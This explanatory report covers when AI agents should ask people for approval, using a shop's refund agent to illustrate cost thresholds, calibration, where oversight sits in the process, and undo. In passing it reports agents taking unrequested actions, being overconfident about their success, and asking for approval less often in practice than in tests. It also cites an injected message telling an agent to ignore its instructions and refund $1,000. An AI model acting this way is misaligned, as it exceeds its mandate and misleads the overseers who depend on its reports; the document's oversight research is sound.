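Editing plans lowered people's confidence in the plans, and controlling actions lowered their confidence in how the assistant carried them out. Editing plans also made the work more mentally demanding, hurried and frustrating, while controlling actions took more effort. The frustration rating is the closest the study comes to measuring discomfort, because the standard version of the question covers how insecure, discouraged, irritated, stressed and annoyed people felt. Approving individual actions had no significant effect on this rating.

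The loss of confidence may have been reasonable. The assistant ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an already old model, and completed only 54% of the tasks correctly without user involvement. It completed 56% with both kinds of control and 47% with plan editing alone, though these overall differences were not significant. People fixed some mistakes and introduced others. They raised the success rate for planning a trip to Japan from 6% to 23% by checking the assistant's actions, but lowered the rate for setting alarms from 95% to 75% by editing a plan that was already correct.

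The study is therefore evidence against the claim that an approval step builds trust by itself. It is weaker evidence about anxiety, because the payments and flights weren't real and participants had little to fear from a mistake. Editing a numbered plan under strict formatting rules is also much harder than pressing "approve". One participant wrote of feeling "slightly nervous" that their plans depended on AI, but He and colleagues did not measure how common that feeling was.

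*When Should Users Check?* (2025) describes an experiment in which 48 people supervised a simulated agent as it filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person tried a version in which the agent stopped for confirmation at chosen points during the task and another in which it asked only at the end. Most people (81%) preferred the checks during the task, and 77% disagreed that these checks disrupted its flow. The checks also cut the average time per task by 36 seconds, or about 14%.

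Those people had a practical reason to want earlier checks, because the researchers had put an error into six of each person's seven tasks. Both arrangements also included a request for confirmation, so the experiment can't show whether being asked is more comfortable than not being asked. More checks aren't always welcome, either. One of the eight people in a preliminary study said "I'd rather do it myself" about having to check every step.

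How strongly people seem to want approval also depends on when and how researchers ask. Students in Pochampally and colleagues' study rated their wish to approve important actions at 4.60 out of 5 after an agent had sent an email without showing it to them. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 US adults to imagine handing tasks to an AI agent, and had those who wanted any automation describe in their own words how it should work. Only 8.8% of the answers explicitly mentioned keeping review, approval or the final say, while 66.2% described an AI that would help or work alongside the person, which may imply some control. Still, people may not think of asking for an approval step until an agent has surprised them.

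None of these studies used an anxiety scale, and only He and colleagues compared people who had an approval step with people who had none. In that comparison, the most relevant so far, the approval step added work and lowered confidence without increasing trust.

### People the decision is about

Patients, job applicants and people asking for a loan usually can't approve an algorithm's output themselves. Any reassurance they get from human review depends on what they believe about the reviewer, and they rarely see the review happen.

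There is some evidence that involving another person increases trust. Wheeler and colleagues' respondents rated their trust in a team of a human and an AI at 3.43 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.02 for an AI agent alone. But they rated a human worker without AI at 3.41, so the human seems to account for nearly all of the difference. The respondents were rating imagined tasks, and 61.9% of them had a positive view of AI.

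Wheeler and colleagues also cite healthcare surveys in which people accepted AI more readily when it assisted professionals than when it replaced them. They mention that patients resist medical AI partly because they fear it will neglect their unique circumstances. A doctor's review could plausibly ease that fear, but only if the patient believes the doctor looked at their case and not just at the AI's conclusion.

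An experiment on loan decisions gave less support for human review. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) showed 267 people a loan decision and varied whether the process included an explanation, human oversight and a way to contest the outcome. Explanations made people feel more fairly informed, and being able to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight had any effect.

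These results may conflict less than they seem to, because people don't trust every human reviewer equally. In one of Dietvorst's experiments, participants could use forecasts made by a previous participant with no special expertise, and they were less willing to accept those forecasts unchanged than the model's. Patients have reasons to trust a doctor that borrowers may not have to trust an unnamed loan officer. Telling people that "a human reviewed this decision" is not enough to reassure them. They would also need to know who the reviewer was and whether the reviewer could have decided differently.

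Signs of human involvement can also be misleading. Feddersen describes research in which people preferred human-adjusted forecasts to purely statistical ones, especially when a human explanation came with them. Feddersen also points out that managers' adjustments can signal that they have reviewed a forecast. A manager might therefore make a small, unnecessary change that reassures colleagues but makes the forecast worse.

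This evidence concerns trust, acceptance, preference or fairness, and none of it measures anxiety. An applicant can consider a rejection fair and still dread the next one. But the loan experiment suggests an alternative to promising applicants that somebody has checked the decision, which is to let them contest it. This gives them some control, and they can find out for themselves whether it works, which they can't do with a reviewer they never meet.

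## Deciding which actions need a person's approval

Every approval point takes somebody's time and may not reassure them, so a designer has to choose which of an agent's actions should require approval. The choice depends on how likely a mistake is, how much harm it would do, and how often the approver would catch it.

### Listing and rating the actions

The designer first lists everything the agent can do, including things nobody expects it to do. If the login the shop's agent uses for refunds also lets it delete customer records, deleting records belongs on the list.

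OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* advises developers to rate each of an agent's tools as low, medium or high risk. The rating depends on whether the tool can change anything or only read, whether its effects are reversible, what account permissions it needs and how much money is at stake. Those factors describe how bad a mistake would be. To decide whether a person should approve an action, the designer also needs to know how likely a mistake is and whether a person would recognise it. That makes four ratings for each action:

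- Size of harm: what the shop, the customer or anyone else would lose if the action were wrong.
- Reversibility: whether someone could undo the action, and would notice the mistake in time to do so.
- Chance of error: how often the agent gets this kind of action wrong, judging by past cases or a trial.
- Ease of judging: whether the approver could tell a good action from a bad one in the time available.

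*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) illustrates reversibility with an agent that has to clean up a downloads folder. If the agent moves an image to the trash, the user has 30 days to restore it. If it deletes the image permanently, the user can't restore it, even though the instruction was the same. The trash helps only if the user notices within 30 days that the file is missing.

The ratings should take an action's details into account, because the same refund tool can pay out $12 or $12,000. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a similar problem for the company's coding agent. The same command can send code to a company's private repository, which is routine, or to a public one, which may leak it.

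For the shop, the ratings might look like this (they are illustrative):

| Action | Harm if wrong | Can the shop undo it? | Chance of error | Can an employee judge it quickly? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | Very small | Nothing to undo | Low | Yes | No approval |
| Refund $20 | Small | Rarely | Low | Yes | No approval |
| Refund $2,000 | Large | Rarely | Low | Yes, with the order and photos | Employee approves |
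| Offer a voucher outside the policy | Medium | Not once the customer has it | High | Only the manager can | Manager approves |
| Answer a legal threat | Large | No | High | No | Lawyer takes over |
| Delete all customer records | Very large | Only from a backup | Low | Yes | Blocked |

The legal threat shows why ease of judging should have a separate column. An employee who can't assess the reply may click "approve" anyway, which would reassure the owner without protecting the shop. When nobody available can judge an action, the designer can send it to someone qualified, limit what the agent may do, or make the action easier to undo.

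The ratings will change as the shop learns how the agent behaves. Zhu and Cai (2026) argue in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* that developers should let an agent do more only where there is evidence that people can detect its failures, recover from them and keep control. A month without complaints would be weak evidence of this if nobody had checked the refunds.

### Comparing the cost of asking with the cost of acting

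The table settles the obvious cases. For those in between, such as a $50 refund, the designer can compare what the shop would lose on average with and without an approval point. The comparison uses six quantities:

- *p* is the chance that the action is wrong.
- *L* is the loss if a wrong action goes ahead.
- *d* is the approver's catch rate, the share of wrong actions they stop.
- *c* is the cost of asking, including the approver's time and the delay.
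- *f* is the chance that the approver refuses a good action.
- *B* is the loss from refusing a good action.

If the agent acts without asking, the expected loss is *pL*. If it asks, the shop pays *c* every time. It still loses *L* when the action is wrong and the approver misses it, which adds *p*(1 − *d*)*L*. It also loses *B* when the approver refuses a good action, which adds (1 − *p*)*fB*. Asking is cheaper when *c* + *p*(1 − *d*)*L* + (1 − *p*)*fB* is less than *pL*, which simplifies to:

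*pdL* > *c* + (1 − *p*)*fB*

The left side is the loss that the approver prevents, and the right side is what it costs to involve them. Solving for *p* gives the error rate above which the agent should ask:

*p* > (*c* + *fB*) / (*dL* + *fB*)

Suppose that checking a refund costs the shop $1, that the employee refuses 2% of good refunds, and that each of these refusals costs $5 in lost goodwill. Wrong refunds cost $50 each, and the employee catches 80% of them. The threshold is then 1.10 / 40.10, so asking the employee saves money once the agent gets more than about 2.7% of refunds wrong.

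Those figures are all illustrative, but Anthropic has measured a catch rate that could replace the 80%. In its test, paid testers stopped only 13.6% of the dangerous commands a coding agent proposed. If the shop's employee did no better with refunds, asking for approval would save money only when the error rate was above about 16%. The size of the loss matters even more. If a wrong refund cost $5,000 and the employee caught 80% of the errors, the threshold would fall to about 0.03%, or one refund in 3,600.

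A careless approver is a reason to ask for approval less often, because each check prevents less loss. With an error rate of 5% and a catch rate of 13.6%, asking about a $50 refund prevents 34 cents of expected loss and costs about $1.10. Skipping the check saves money, but the agent's errors still lose the shop an average of $2.50 per refund. The shop would do better to help the employee catch more mistakes or to make the agent more accurate.

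A shop usually knows the size of a refund better than the chance that it is wrong, so it may prefer to turn the rule into a spending limit. Suppose 1% of refunds are wrong and the shop loses the whole amount each time. Asking an employee then saves more than it costs for refunds above about $137 if the employee catches 80% of the wrong ones, or above about $808 if the employee catches 13.6%. Under the $137 limit, the $120 refund for the torn coat would go through unchecked. If the agent mistakenly proposed $1,200 for the same coat, the employee would check it because it exceeds the limit.

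*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) offers a simpler rule, which is to escalate if the agent's estimated chance of success is below a threshold, the action is irreversible, or it exceeds a spending limit. This rule is easy to program, but a single confidence threshold can't suit both $50 and $5,000 refunds. The rule would also hold every email for approval, however trivial, because sending an email is irreversible.

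The expected-cost rule compares asking only with acting, but forbidding the action may be better than either. Suppose a deletion has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a mistake that would cost the shop $500,000. An approver who catches 13.6% of such mistakes prevents $68 of the $500 expected loss and leaves $432, so asking is worthwhile but doesn't make the deletion safe. The rule also treats this risk as equivalent to a certain loss of $500, although the shop might not survive losing $500,000. If *L* counts only the shop's money, the shop will ask too rarely about actions that harm its customers.

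### Adding the value of reassurance

So far the rule counts only protection. If being asked also makes people more comfortable, the designer can add the value of that comfort, *r*, to the left side:

*pdL* + *r* > *c* + (1 − *p*)*fB*

If reassurance is worth 50 cents per refund, the threshold error rate for a $50 loss and a catch rate of 80% falls from 2.7% to about 1.5%. This changes the decision only if the agent's error rate is between those two figures. Above 2.7%, the shop would ask for approval anyway, and below 1.5%, the extra 50 cents isn't enough to justify the interruption. For a $5,000 loss, the threshold falls from about 0.03% to 0.015%, which will rarely matter because most agents will have a higher error rate than that.

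Reassurance may be the deciding reason to require approval for emails. Many emails would do little damage if they were wrong, but the students who used OpenClaw still wanted it to ask before sending one. A designer who considered only the damage might let the agent send such emails unchecked and upset the people it was supposed to help.

The experiments described earlier don't provide a dollar value for *r*, which may be negative. If approving a refund makes people 50 cents worse off because they worry about being blamed, the threshold rises to about 4%. Requiring approval may make the shop's owner calmer but the employee more anxious, so *r* has to include both effects.

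A large enough *r* would justify asking even if the approver caught nothing. In the example, once reassurance is worth more than $1.10, the shop should ask about every refund, whatever the catch rate. The designer should therefore do the calculation without *r* first. If asking is worthwhile only when *r* is included, the approval point is there mainly for comfort, and a list of completed refunds or a cancel button might provide that comfort at lower cost.

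### Chow's reject option and Horvitz's calendar assistant

Rules of this kind are much older than AI agents. *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (Chow, 1957) treated reading smudged or badly printed characters as a problem of minimising expected loss. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) then described the best rule for when a machine should decline to identify a character.

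In the usual statement of Chow's rule, a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 and declining to answer carries a smaller penalty, *c*. The machine should answer only if the probability that its best answer is correct is above 1 − *c*. If *c* is 0.2, that probability must be above 80%. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that it makes no difference whether the probability is 88% or 96%, since both are above the threshold. The shop likewise only needs to know whether its agent's error rate is above or below 2.7%.

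The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) notes that a machine should always answer unless declining is less harmful than a mistake. In the shop, this condition is stricter because the approver also makes mistakes. If a wrong refund costs $5 and the employee catches 13.6% of them, asking the employee prevents at most 68 cents of loss on average, so a $1 check is never worthwhile.

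If the approver never makes a mistake (*d* = 1 and *f* = 0), the shop's formula becomes Chow's rule, and the agent should ask when its confidence is below 1 − *c*/*L*. That is 98% for a $1 check and a $50 loss. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives the same threshold for language models. An approver who catches 80% of wrong refunds lowers the threshold to 97.3%, and one who catches 13.6% lowers it to 84%.

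*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) also allows for a fallible helper, but the helper is a stronger model instead of a person. A small model passes its work to the stronger one, which does the task itself and gets it right with probability *q*. At the end of the task, passing it on is worthwhile if the small model's confidence is below *q* minus the ratio of the cost of doing so to the loss from an error. With *q* at 80% and the shop's $1 cost and $50 loss, that threshold is 78%. It is much lower than the 97.3% for an approver, because a helper who starts again can replace a good answer with a bad one, whereas an approver who checks a proposal will usually let a good one through. An employee who ignored the agent's proposal and worked out each refund from scratch would be more like Shaikh's stronger model.

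*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) added the option of asking the user. LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft Outlook, estimated from an email's text how likely the user was to want to schedule something, then did nothing, asked the user or tried to create the appointment. Horvitz gave each choice one score for when the user wanted help and another for when they didn't, and weighted each score by the probability of that situation.

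For example, suppose that LookOut scores 1 if it helps a user who wants help or leaves alone a user who doesn't. It scores 0.2 if it fails to help a user who wants help, and 0 if it helps a user who doesn't. Asking first scores 0.8 if the user wants help and 0.6 if not. LookOut should then do nothing if the chance that the user wants help is below 40%, ask if it is between 40% and 75%, and act if it is above 75%. These scores are invented, and Horvitz stresses that such scores depend on the situation. Someone concentrating on other work will be more annoyed by unwanted help, so the system should be surer before it acts.

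LookOut let users set the scores or the two thresholds themselves. Users who find it reassuring to be asked can then widen the middle range, and nobody has to work out what that reassurance is worth. The shop could let its employees ask for more approvals than the rule requires, but shouldn't let them turn off the checks that protect customers.

### How well agents decide when to ask

A designer could let the agent decide when to ask for approval instead of fixing the approval points in advance. Pochampally, who also co-wrote the study of students using OpenClaw, tested this with ten models and 156 short scenarios. In each scenario, the model could act, ask permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. The scenarios included 48 pairs meant to differ in only one feature.

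The models responded most strongly to whether the user had requested the action. They acted 78 to 100 percentage points less often when the user hadn't. They also acted less often when the action was irreversible, by 17 to 63 points depending on the model, and when the stakes were higher, by 0 to 65 points. Whether other people would see the result made almost no difference. The estimates for stakes and reversibility are rough because 13 of the 24 pairs used for them also changed something else.

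Pochampally then had the models carry out 48 of the scenarios with simulated tools, and every model asked less often than it had when judging proposed actions. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite asked in 47.5% of cases when judging and 4.2% when acting. The two tests differed in several ways, so the cause is unclear, but a developer who tests an agent only on hypothetical actions may overestimate how often it will stop to ask.

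The models did much better with explicit rules. Three of them applied written policies with 97.3% to 100% accuracy, averaged over cases where they should act and cases where they should ask, and their only errors were unnecessary questions. The shop should therefore give its agent a rule such as "ask before any refund over $137" rather than "check with us about anything risky". Where a single missed request could be expensive, software should enforce the rule whether or not the agent follows it.

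*PersonaCUABench* (2026), which tests agents that operate computers for simulated users, also found that explicit instructions affect how often agents ask. On tasks that involved taking an action, agents asked in 78% of cases when the user wanted to review it first, and in 16% when the user had told them to act. They were worse at noticing what users had left out. On tasks that involved finding information, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, while no other model exceeded 5%. Of the 609 questions the models asked, only 24% concerned something the user had omitted, and 53% concerned something the user had already told them.

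Missing facts can make an approval point less useful. If the agent guesses which order a complaint is about, the employee may see a reasonable refund and never learn that the agent guessed. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested how agents handle such gaps by removing or obscuring facts in 300 programming and database tasks. With all the facts, four models each solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts. When they had to notice what was missing and ask for it, they solved 5% to 39%. Newer models may do better, and training can help. When the researchers rewarded a smaller model for finding the gaps and asking relevant questions, it improved at both asking and completing tasks.

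The best time to ask also depends on what else the person has to do. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model several agents that rely on the same person for answers. They treat interrupting the person, taking up the person's time and leaving tasks unfinished as separate drawbacks. An agent with other work to do may do better to ask early, since it can keep working while it waits. It can also keep looking for the answer and withdraw the question if it finds one.

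In this model, no method that ranks each agent's question separately always gives the best order, because answering one question delays the others. In simulations, a method that estimates how pairs of tasks delay each other cut costs by 18% to 31% on average compared with three standard rules. Wang and colleagues assume that the person's answers are always right, but real approvers make mistakes. Their model still shows why the shop shouldn't treat *c* as fixed. If a backlog raised the cost of each check from $1 to $3, the threshold for a $50 refund would rise from 2.7% to 7.7%.

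### Why an agent's stated confidence is a weak trigger

To apply the rule, the agent needs an estimate of *p* for each refund. It could use its own confidence as the estimate and ask a person for approval whenever that falls below 97.3%. This works only if the agent is calibrated, meaning that when it reports 90% confidence, it is right about 90% of the time.

Agents often overestimate how likely they are to succeed. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) found that some agents predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded on only 22% of tasks. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) reports that tools such as web search make agents overconfident because these tools can return unreliable results. This is a concern for any agent that looks things up before it acts.

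DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested models' confidence separately from their decisions to ask a person. Eight models made predictions, such as whether a hotel guest would cancel, and then chose whether to act on them or escalate to a person. In most tests, the researchers told the model how accurate a simple prediction rule was for similar cases. GPT-5-mini escalated half the time when that accuracy was about 53%, while GPT-5-nano did so at about 91%. If a mistake is four times as bad as asking, a model should escalate when accuracy is below 75%, so GPT-5-mini would ask too rarely and GPT-5-nano too often. When the researchers withheld the accuracy figure, the models were overconfident in 66% of the combinations of model and case type.

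After the researchers trained a small model to calculate the expected cost step by step, it made almost no mistakes about when to escalate, as long as it was given the accuracy figure. The training did not teach it to estimate that figure reliably. When the figure was missing, the model made one up, and its decisions were right only about 84% of the time. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also prove that, under their rule, the expected cost rises as the agent's confidence moves further from its true accuracy. Shaikh similarly argues that improving calibration matters more than improving the rule.

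Suppose the shop's agent reports 99% confidence in each of 500 past refunds. Under the rule, it should have paid them all without asking, since a 1% chance of error is below 2.7%. But when staff check the refunds, they find only 460 were right, so the true error rate is 8%. At that rate, each unchecked $50 refund costs the shop about $2.11 more on average than asking would have. The shop can correct for this by treating a report of 99% as 92%. It also has to keep checking some of the refunds the agent is sure about, or it will never discover these mistakes.

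One correction may not suit every kind of action. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that when the estimated probabilities are wrong, Chow's rule no longer gives the best balance between errors and rejections, and separate thresholds for different classes can work better. The shop could likewise set one threshold for damaged goods and another for missing parcels.

Kaddour and colleagues got the best-calibrated estimates from agents by telling them to look for bugs in the work. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes rewarding an agent during training when its confidence matched its results. The agent became better at predicting which tasks it would fail, but not at predicting which attempts at the same task would fail. Such an agent might learn that complaints about damaged goods are hard, yet still not know which of its refunds for them were wrong. The paper's clearest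 results came from two text-based games.

Better calibration won't help much with the largest refunds. For a $5,000 loss, the agent should act alone only if its error rate is below about 0.03%. To be 95% sure the rate is that low, the shop would need to check about 11,000 comparable refunds and find no mistakes. Few shops will have that much evidence, so large refunds should go to a person regardless of the agent's confidence.

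Confidence is more useful for choosing which smaller refunds to check. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents' confidence consistently exceeded their success rate but could still help rank cases. An employee with time to check 50 of the day's 400 refunds could therefore start with those the agent is least confident about, giving priority to larger amounts. This won't catch every bad refund, because an agent that has been tricked may still be confident. OpenAI's guide gives the example of a message that tells an agent to ignore its instructions and refund $1,000 to the sender.

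## Choosing where in the process the person decides

A shop can have a person oversee its AI agent's refunds before the agent starts work, while it works or after it finishes. If the agent tries to refund $1,200 for a $120 coat, a limit that the owner set last month might block the payment, or the payment might wait for an employee's approval. If the only check is the bookkeeper's review of the accounts on Friday, the bookkeeper will find the mistake after the money has gone.

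The table compares eight positions. Its last column is an inference from what people can do at each one, not a measured effect.

| Position | What the person sees | What they can still prevent | How long the agent waits | Worry it may ease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting limits beforehand | Kinds of action, but no real cases | Anything the limits cover | Not at all | Harm nobody can undo |
| Approving a plan | The intended steps | The whole task | Once, until someone answers | Not knowing what comes next |
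| Approving each action | The exact payment or message | That action | Every time, until someone answers | Not knowing what comes next, being unable to stop it, harm nobody can undo |
| Taking over a step | The work so far | Mistakes in that step | Until the person hands back | Being unable to stop it, blame for the agent's mistakes |
| Watching and interrupting | Actions as they happen | Whatever the agent has not yet done | Not at all, or for a fixed delay | Being unable to stop it |
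| Reviewing the result | The finished work | Its release, if it is still a draft | Until someone answers, if it is a draft | Blame for unread work |
| Checking samples or batches | Some cases, or many together | Payments in a held batch, or repeats of a mistake | Until the batch is due, or not at all | Not knowing how the agent behaves |
| Handling cases passed up | Cases that the system flags | Mistakes in those cases | Only in those cases | Harm nobody can undo, if the system flags it |

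### Before the agent starts

Limits on the agent protect the shop without making anyone wait. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) describes withholding tools that an agent doesn't need and "fencing" the others so that they reject certain targets or values. If the shop's payment tool rejected any refund larger than the price of the order, it would stop the $1,200 payment even when nobody was watching.

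Many users rely on written instructions instead. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. Some kept lists of things the agent must never delete, but most steered their agents mainly through prompts. Several felt they had little control over how the agents worked.

People who set limits must also judge cases they haven't seen yet, and they often put off the decision. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. One group decided on every action. Another decided only on the ten actions that an automatic reviewer passed to them, including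 all seven unrequested ones. A third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

The people who set rules blocked 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% for those asked to approve every action and 54% for those with the automatic reviewer. The rule-setters had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day. They then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, while the people asked to approve every action let through 40%. Yet all three groups reported a high level of control, with no reliable difference between them.

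Yan assigned some later participants only to the group with rules, so the comparison wasn't fully random, and the difference from the automatic reviewer was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple tests. Some of the unrequested actions may also have been welcome, since everyone in the rules group who was asked let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight. Still, a rule set to "ask" limits nothing by itself, so a firm cap on refunds would protect the shop more than a settings page on which its staff mostly choose "ask".

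With plan approval, the agent lists its intended steps and waits once for approval. This addresses worry about what the agent will do next more directly than a limit does. Shape of AI suggests that at this point the agent also request the permissions it will probably need, so users don't come back to a task that stopped halfway. The developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study drafted plans with their agents because changing a design was easier than changing finished code. But when they later reviewed the code, several treated the plan as a faithful account of what the agent had done.

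A person who approves an AI agent's plan can still miss mistakes the agent makes while carrying it out. Suppose a shop's agent plans to look up the order for a torn coat, refund its price and email the customer. An employee approves the plan because the steps are right. The agent then misreads the $120 price and tries to pay $1,200. The employee couldn't spot the mistake in the plan because it gave no amount, but a request to approve the payment would show $1,200 beside the $120 order.

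Suppose the agent plans to refund the $120 and also send a replacement coat. Anyone who reads the plan carefully can see that the shop would compensate the customer twice. With action approval, one employee sees a $120 refund for a torn $120 coat and approves it. An hour later, a colleague sees a request to replace a torn coat and approves that. Each action looks right to the employee who approves it because neither employee sees the other action.

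### While the agent works

Action approval shows the person an actual amount and recipient, and the agent does nothing until they answer. It can ease every worry except the one about blame.

An approved action can also have effects that the request didn't show. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a database update that succeeds but also creates a notification nobody approved. In the shop, an employee might approve a corrected delivery date without knowing that the change triggers an email to the customer. The researchers built a system called EffectMatch that holds an agent's changes in a controlled environment and compares them with what the application approved before making them final. In tests on 206 business tasks, it stopped every incorrect change and let every correct run through. It works only for effects it can hold back, so it can't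 stop an email that has already been sent.

Sometimes the person does the step instead of approving it. OpenAI's browser agent, for example, stops at certain steps, summarises its progress and asks the user to take over. Shape of AI notes that the user can then hand control back. This suits steps that only the user can or should do, such as entering a password. It may ease the worry about blame, since people then answer for their own work rather than an agent's.

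But a person who takes over halfway has to work out what the agent has already done. An employee who takes over the payment, for example, needs to know whether the agent has sent the customer an apology that promises a refund. Returning control to the agent can be difficult too. One of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed found that an agent "doesn't get back on track" after a correction, and had to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. Zhu and Cai warn against treating a takeover button as proof of effective control.

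Someone who only watches an agent has to notice a bad refund in time to stop it. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers rarely watched their agents work and instead noticed trouble through indirect signs, such as a task taking unusually long. The researchers suspect that developers saw little need to watch because they gave agents small tasks that finished quickly. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), another survey of software practitioners, found that 30.8% reviewed changes step by step, and 42.1% sometimes cut short or skipped their review of the agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information.

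Watching an agent can also be unpleasant. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised agents on websites designed to manipulate users, with the agent's written plan on one side of the screen and its live actions on the other. The split screen narrowed their attention, so they noticed fewer of the manipulative designs. It also increased their mental effort and made them feel less in control.

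In the noise experiments, an unused stop button reduced the effects of noise, but nobody had to watch for the noise because a loud burst is impossible to miss. A wrong refund looks much like a right one, so a stop button for refunds is useful only to someone who keeps checking. A stop button will probably reassure people more if software alerts them when something unusual happens.

### After the agent finishes

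*GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which describes software for running agents' actions, argues for having people judge an action's results, because these are often much easier for them to check than the code or command beforehand. A shop owner who can't read code can still see whether a spreadsheet of orders is sorted correctly.

People still miss errors when they review finished work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies in which people checking a computer-using agent's work overlooked small but important errors in the long record of its steps. A new interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident. It had no meaningful effect on their accuracy, so measuring confidence alone would have made the interface look more successful than it was.

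Reviewing results may help most with the worry about being blamed for mistakes. In a study by Dhanorkar and colleagues, one developer read and approved every line of an agent's code for serious projects because coworkers relied on the developer to know exactly how the code worked. Others let agents "run wild" on prototypes that nobody would depend on.

A review can prevent harm only if it happens before the result takes effect. If an agent saves its reply to a customer as a draft, a reviewer can fix a misleading statement before the customer sees it, but once the agent has sent the reply, the reviewer can only correct it.

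The same is true of checking refunds in groups. If the shop holds the day's refunds until five o'clock, an employee can still refuse any of them, and may notice that one customer is about to receive three. But customers have to wait for hours. If the agent pays immediately and the employee checks a sample in the evening, nobody waits, but the check can only prevent future mistakes.

Checking a random sample works well for finding frequent mistakes but poorly for finding a rare disaster. Suppose the agent pays 400 refunds in a day, 32 of them wrong, and the employee checks 50 at random. The sample has a 99% chance of containing at least one wrong refund, so the shop will almost certainly learn that it has a problem. On average, though, the sample will contain only about four of the wrong refunds, and the other 28 will go unchecked. If only one refund was wrong, the sample would have a one-in-eight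 chance of including it.

### Cases the system passes up

An approval point can be fixed or conditional. Safin and Balta use "checkpoint" for a pause that always happens at a certain step, and "escalation" for one that the agent starts when it judges that it shouldn't continue alone. With escalation, a person sees only the flagged cases, and the others go through without delay.

Safin and Balta give the example of a public organisation whose agent sorts incoming documents and emails each one to the responsible department. The designers considered having an expert approve every email. As the sorting became more accurate, they left out this checkpoint and sent an expert only the documents for which the agent's confidence fell below a threshold. Safin and Balta consider this acceptable partly because the people who receive the emails can correct mistakes. That works if the recipients notice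 the mistakes and if the wrong department can read the document without causing harm.

Agents are often overconfident, so it helps to have triggers for human review that don't depend on how confident they are. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes a design in which the software that coordinates several agents can also request a review when it detects unusual behaviour or rising costs. The shop's software could pause all payments after ten refunds in five minutes, even if the agent was confident about each one.

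Escalation demands the least of the owner, but an afternoon without escalations may mean only that the agent didn't recognise a problem, so someone still has to check a sample of the cases it didn't flag.

### Undo as an alternative to approval

Approving actions in advance takes someone's time for every action, whereas undoing them takes time only when there is a mistake. Suppose the agent updates 1,000 stock records and gets 20 wrong. At $1 per check, checking every update before it is made would cost $1,000. Reversing the 20 mistakes at $10 each would cost $200, as long as someone found the mistakes before they did any damage.

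In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sort actions into five classes by how far someone can reverse them, and suggest a policy for each. The shop examples here are illustrative:

- **No effect**, such as looking up an order. The agent acts alone.
- **Restorable**, such as editing a private stock note when the old version is saved. The agent acts, then tells someone.
- **Compensable**, such as ordering packaging that the shop can return for a fixed fee. The agent asks, or spends from a budget approved in advance.
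- **Hard to recover**, such as a refund that only the customer can send back. The agent asks every time.
- **Irreversible**, such as emailing a customer's details to a stranger. The agent never acts without a person's authorisation.

Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for an action to be restorable: the system must have a full record of how things were, the person or agent must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and nobody outside may have seen or acted on the change. An undo command alone is therefore not enough. A refund usually fails the second condition and an email the third.

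Undoing an agent's action can also erase other people's work. The researchers had an agent edit a file, added a later edit to another paragraph, and then restored the original file. In all four versions of the test, this erased both edits. A method that merged the changes removed only the agent's edit. When both edits affected the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. Similarly, if the shop reversed a wrong stock count by restoring yesterday's records, it would lose today's sales records.

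Only a minority of actions can be fully undone. Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools that agents can use, and 203 of them could change something. They labelled 115 of these irreversible and only 31 restorable. The labels are uncertain. One of the two researchers reviewed 148 labels, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions, and agreed with just 75. Most of the disagreements put the tool in a less reversible class, so the original labels may overstate how many actions can be undone. Research on the subject is also thin. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, found a way to reverse an agent's decisions or their effects in only 27.

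Tasks with many steps are even harder to undo. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes rollback as returning the agent to a saved state and carrying out a compensating action for each effect the agent has had on the world. If the shop's agent has issued a refund, emailed the customer and updated the stock count, resetting the agent doesn't reverse the refund or recall the email.

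Designers can often make an action reversible by adding a draft stage. In what Safin and Balta call "write staging", the agent creates a provisional record that becomes official only when someone commits it. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) likewise recommends drafts, trial runs and recycle bins wherever possible. When an action can't be undone, Patil and colleagues recommend limiting the damage in advance, for example by letting an agent read email but not send it.

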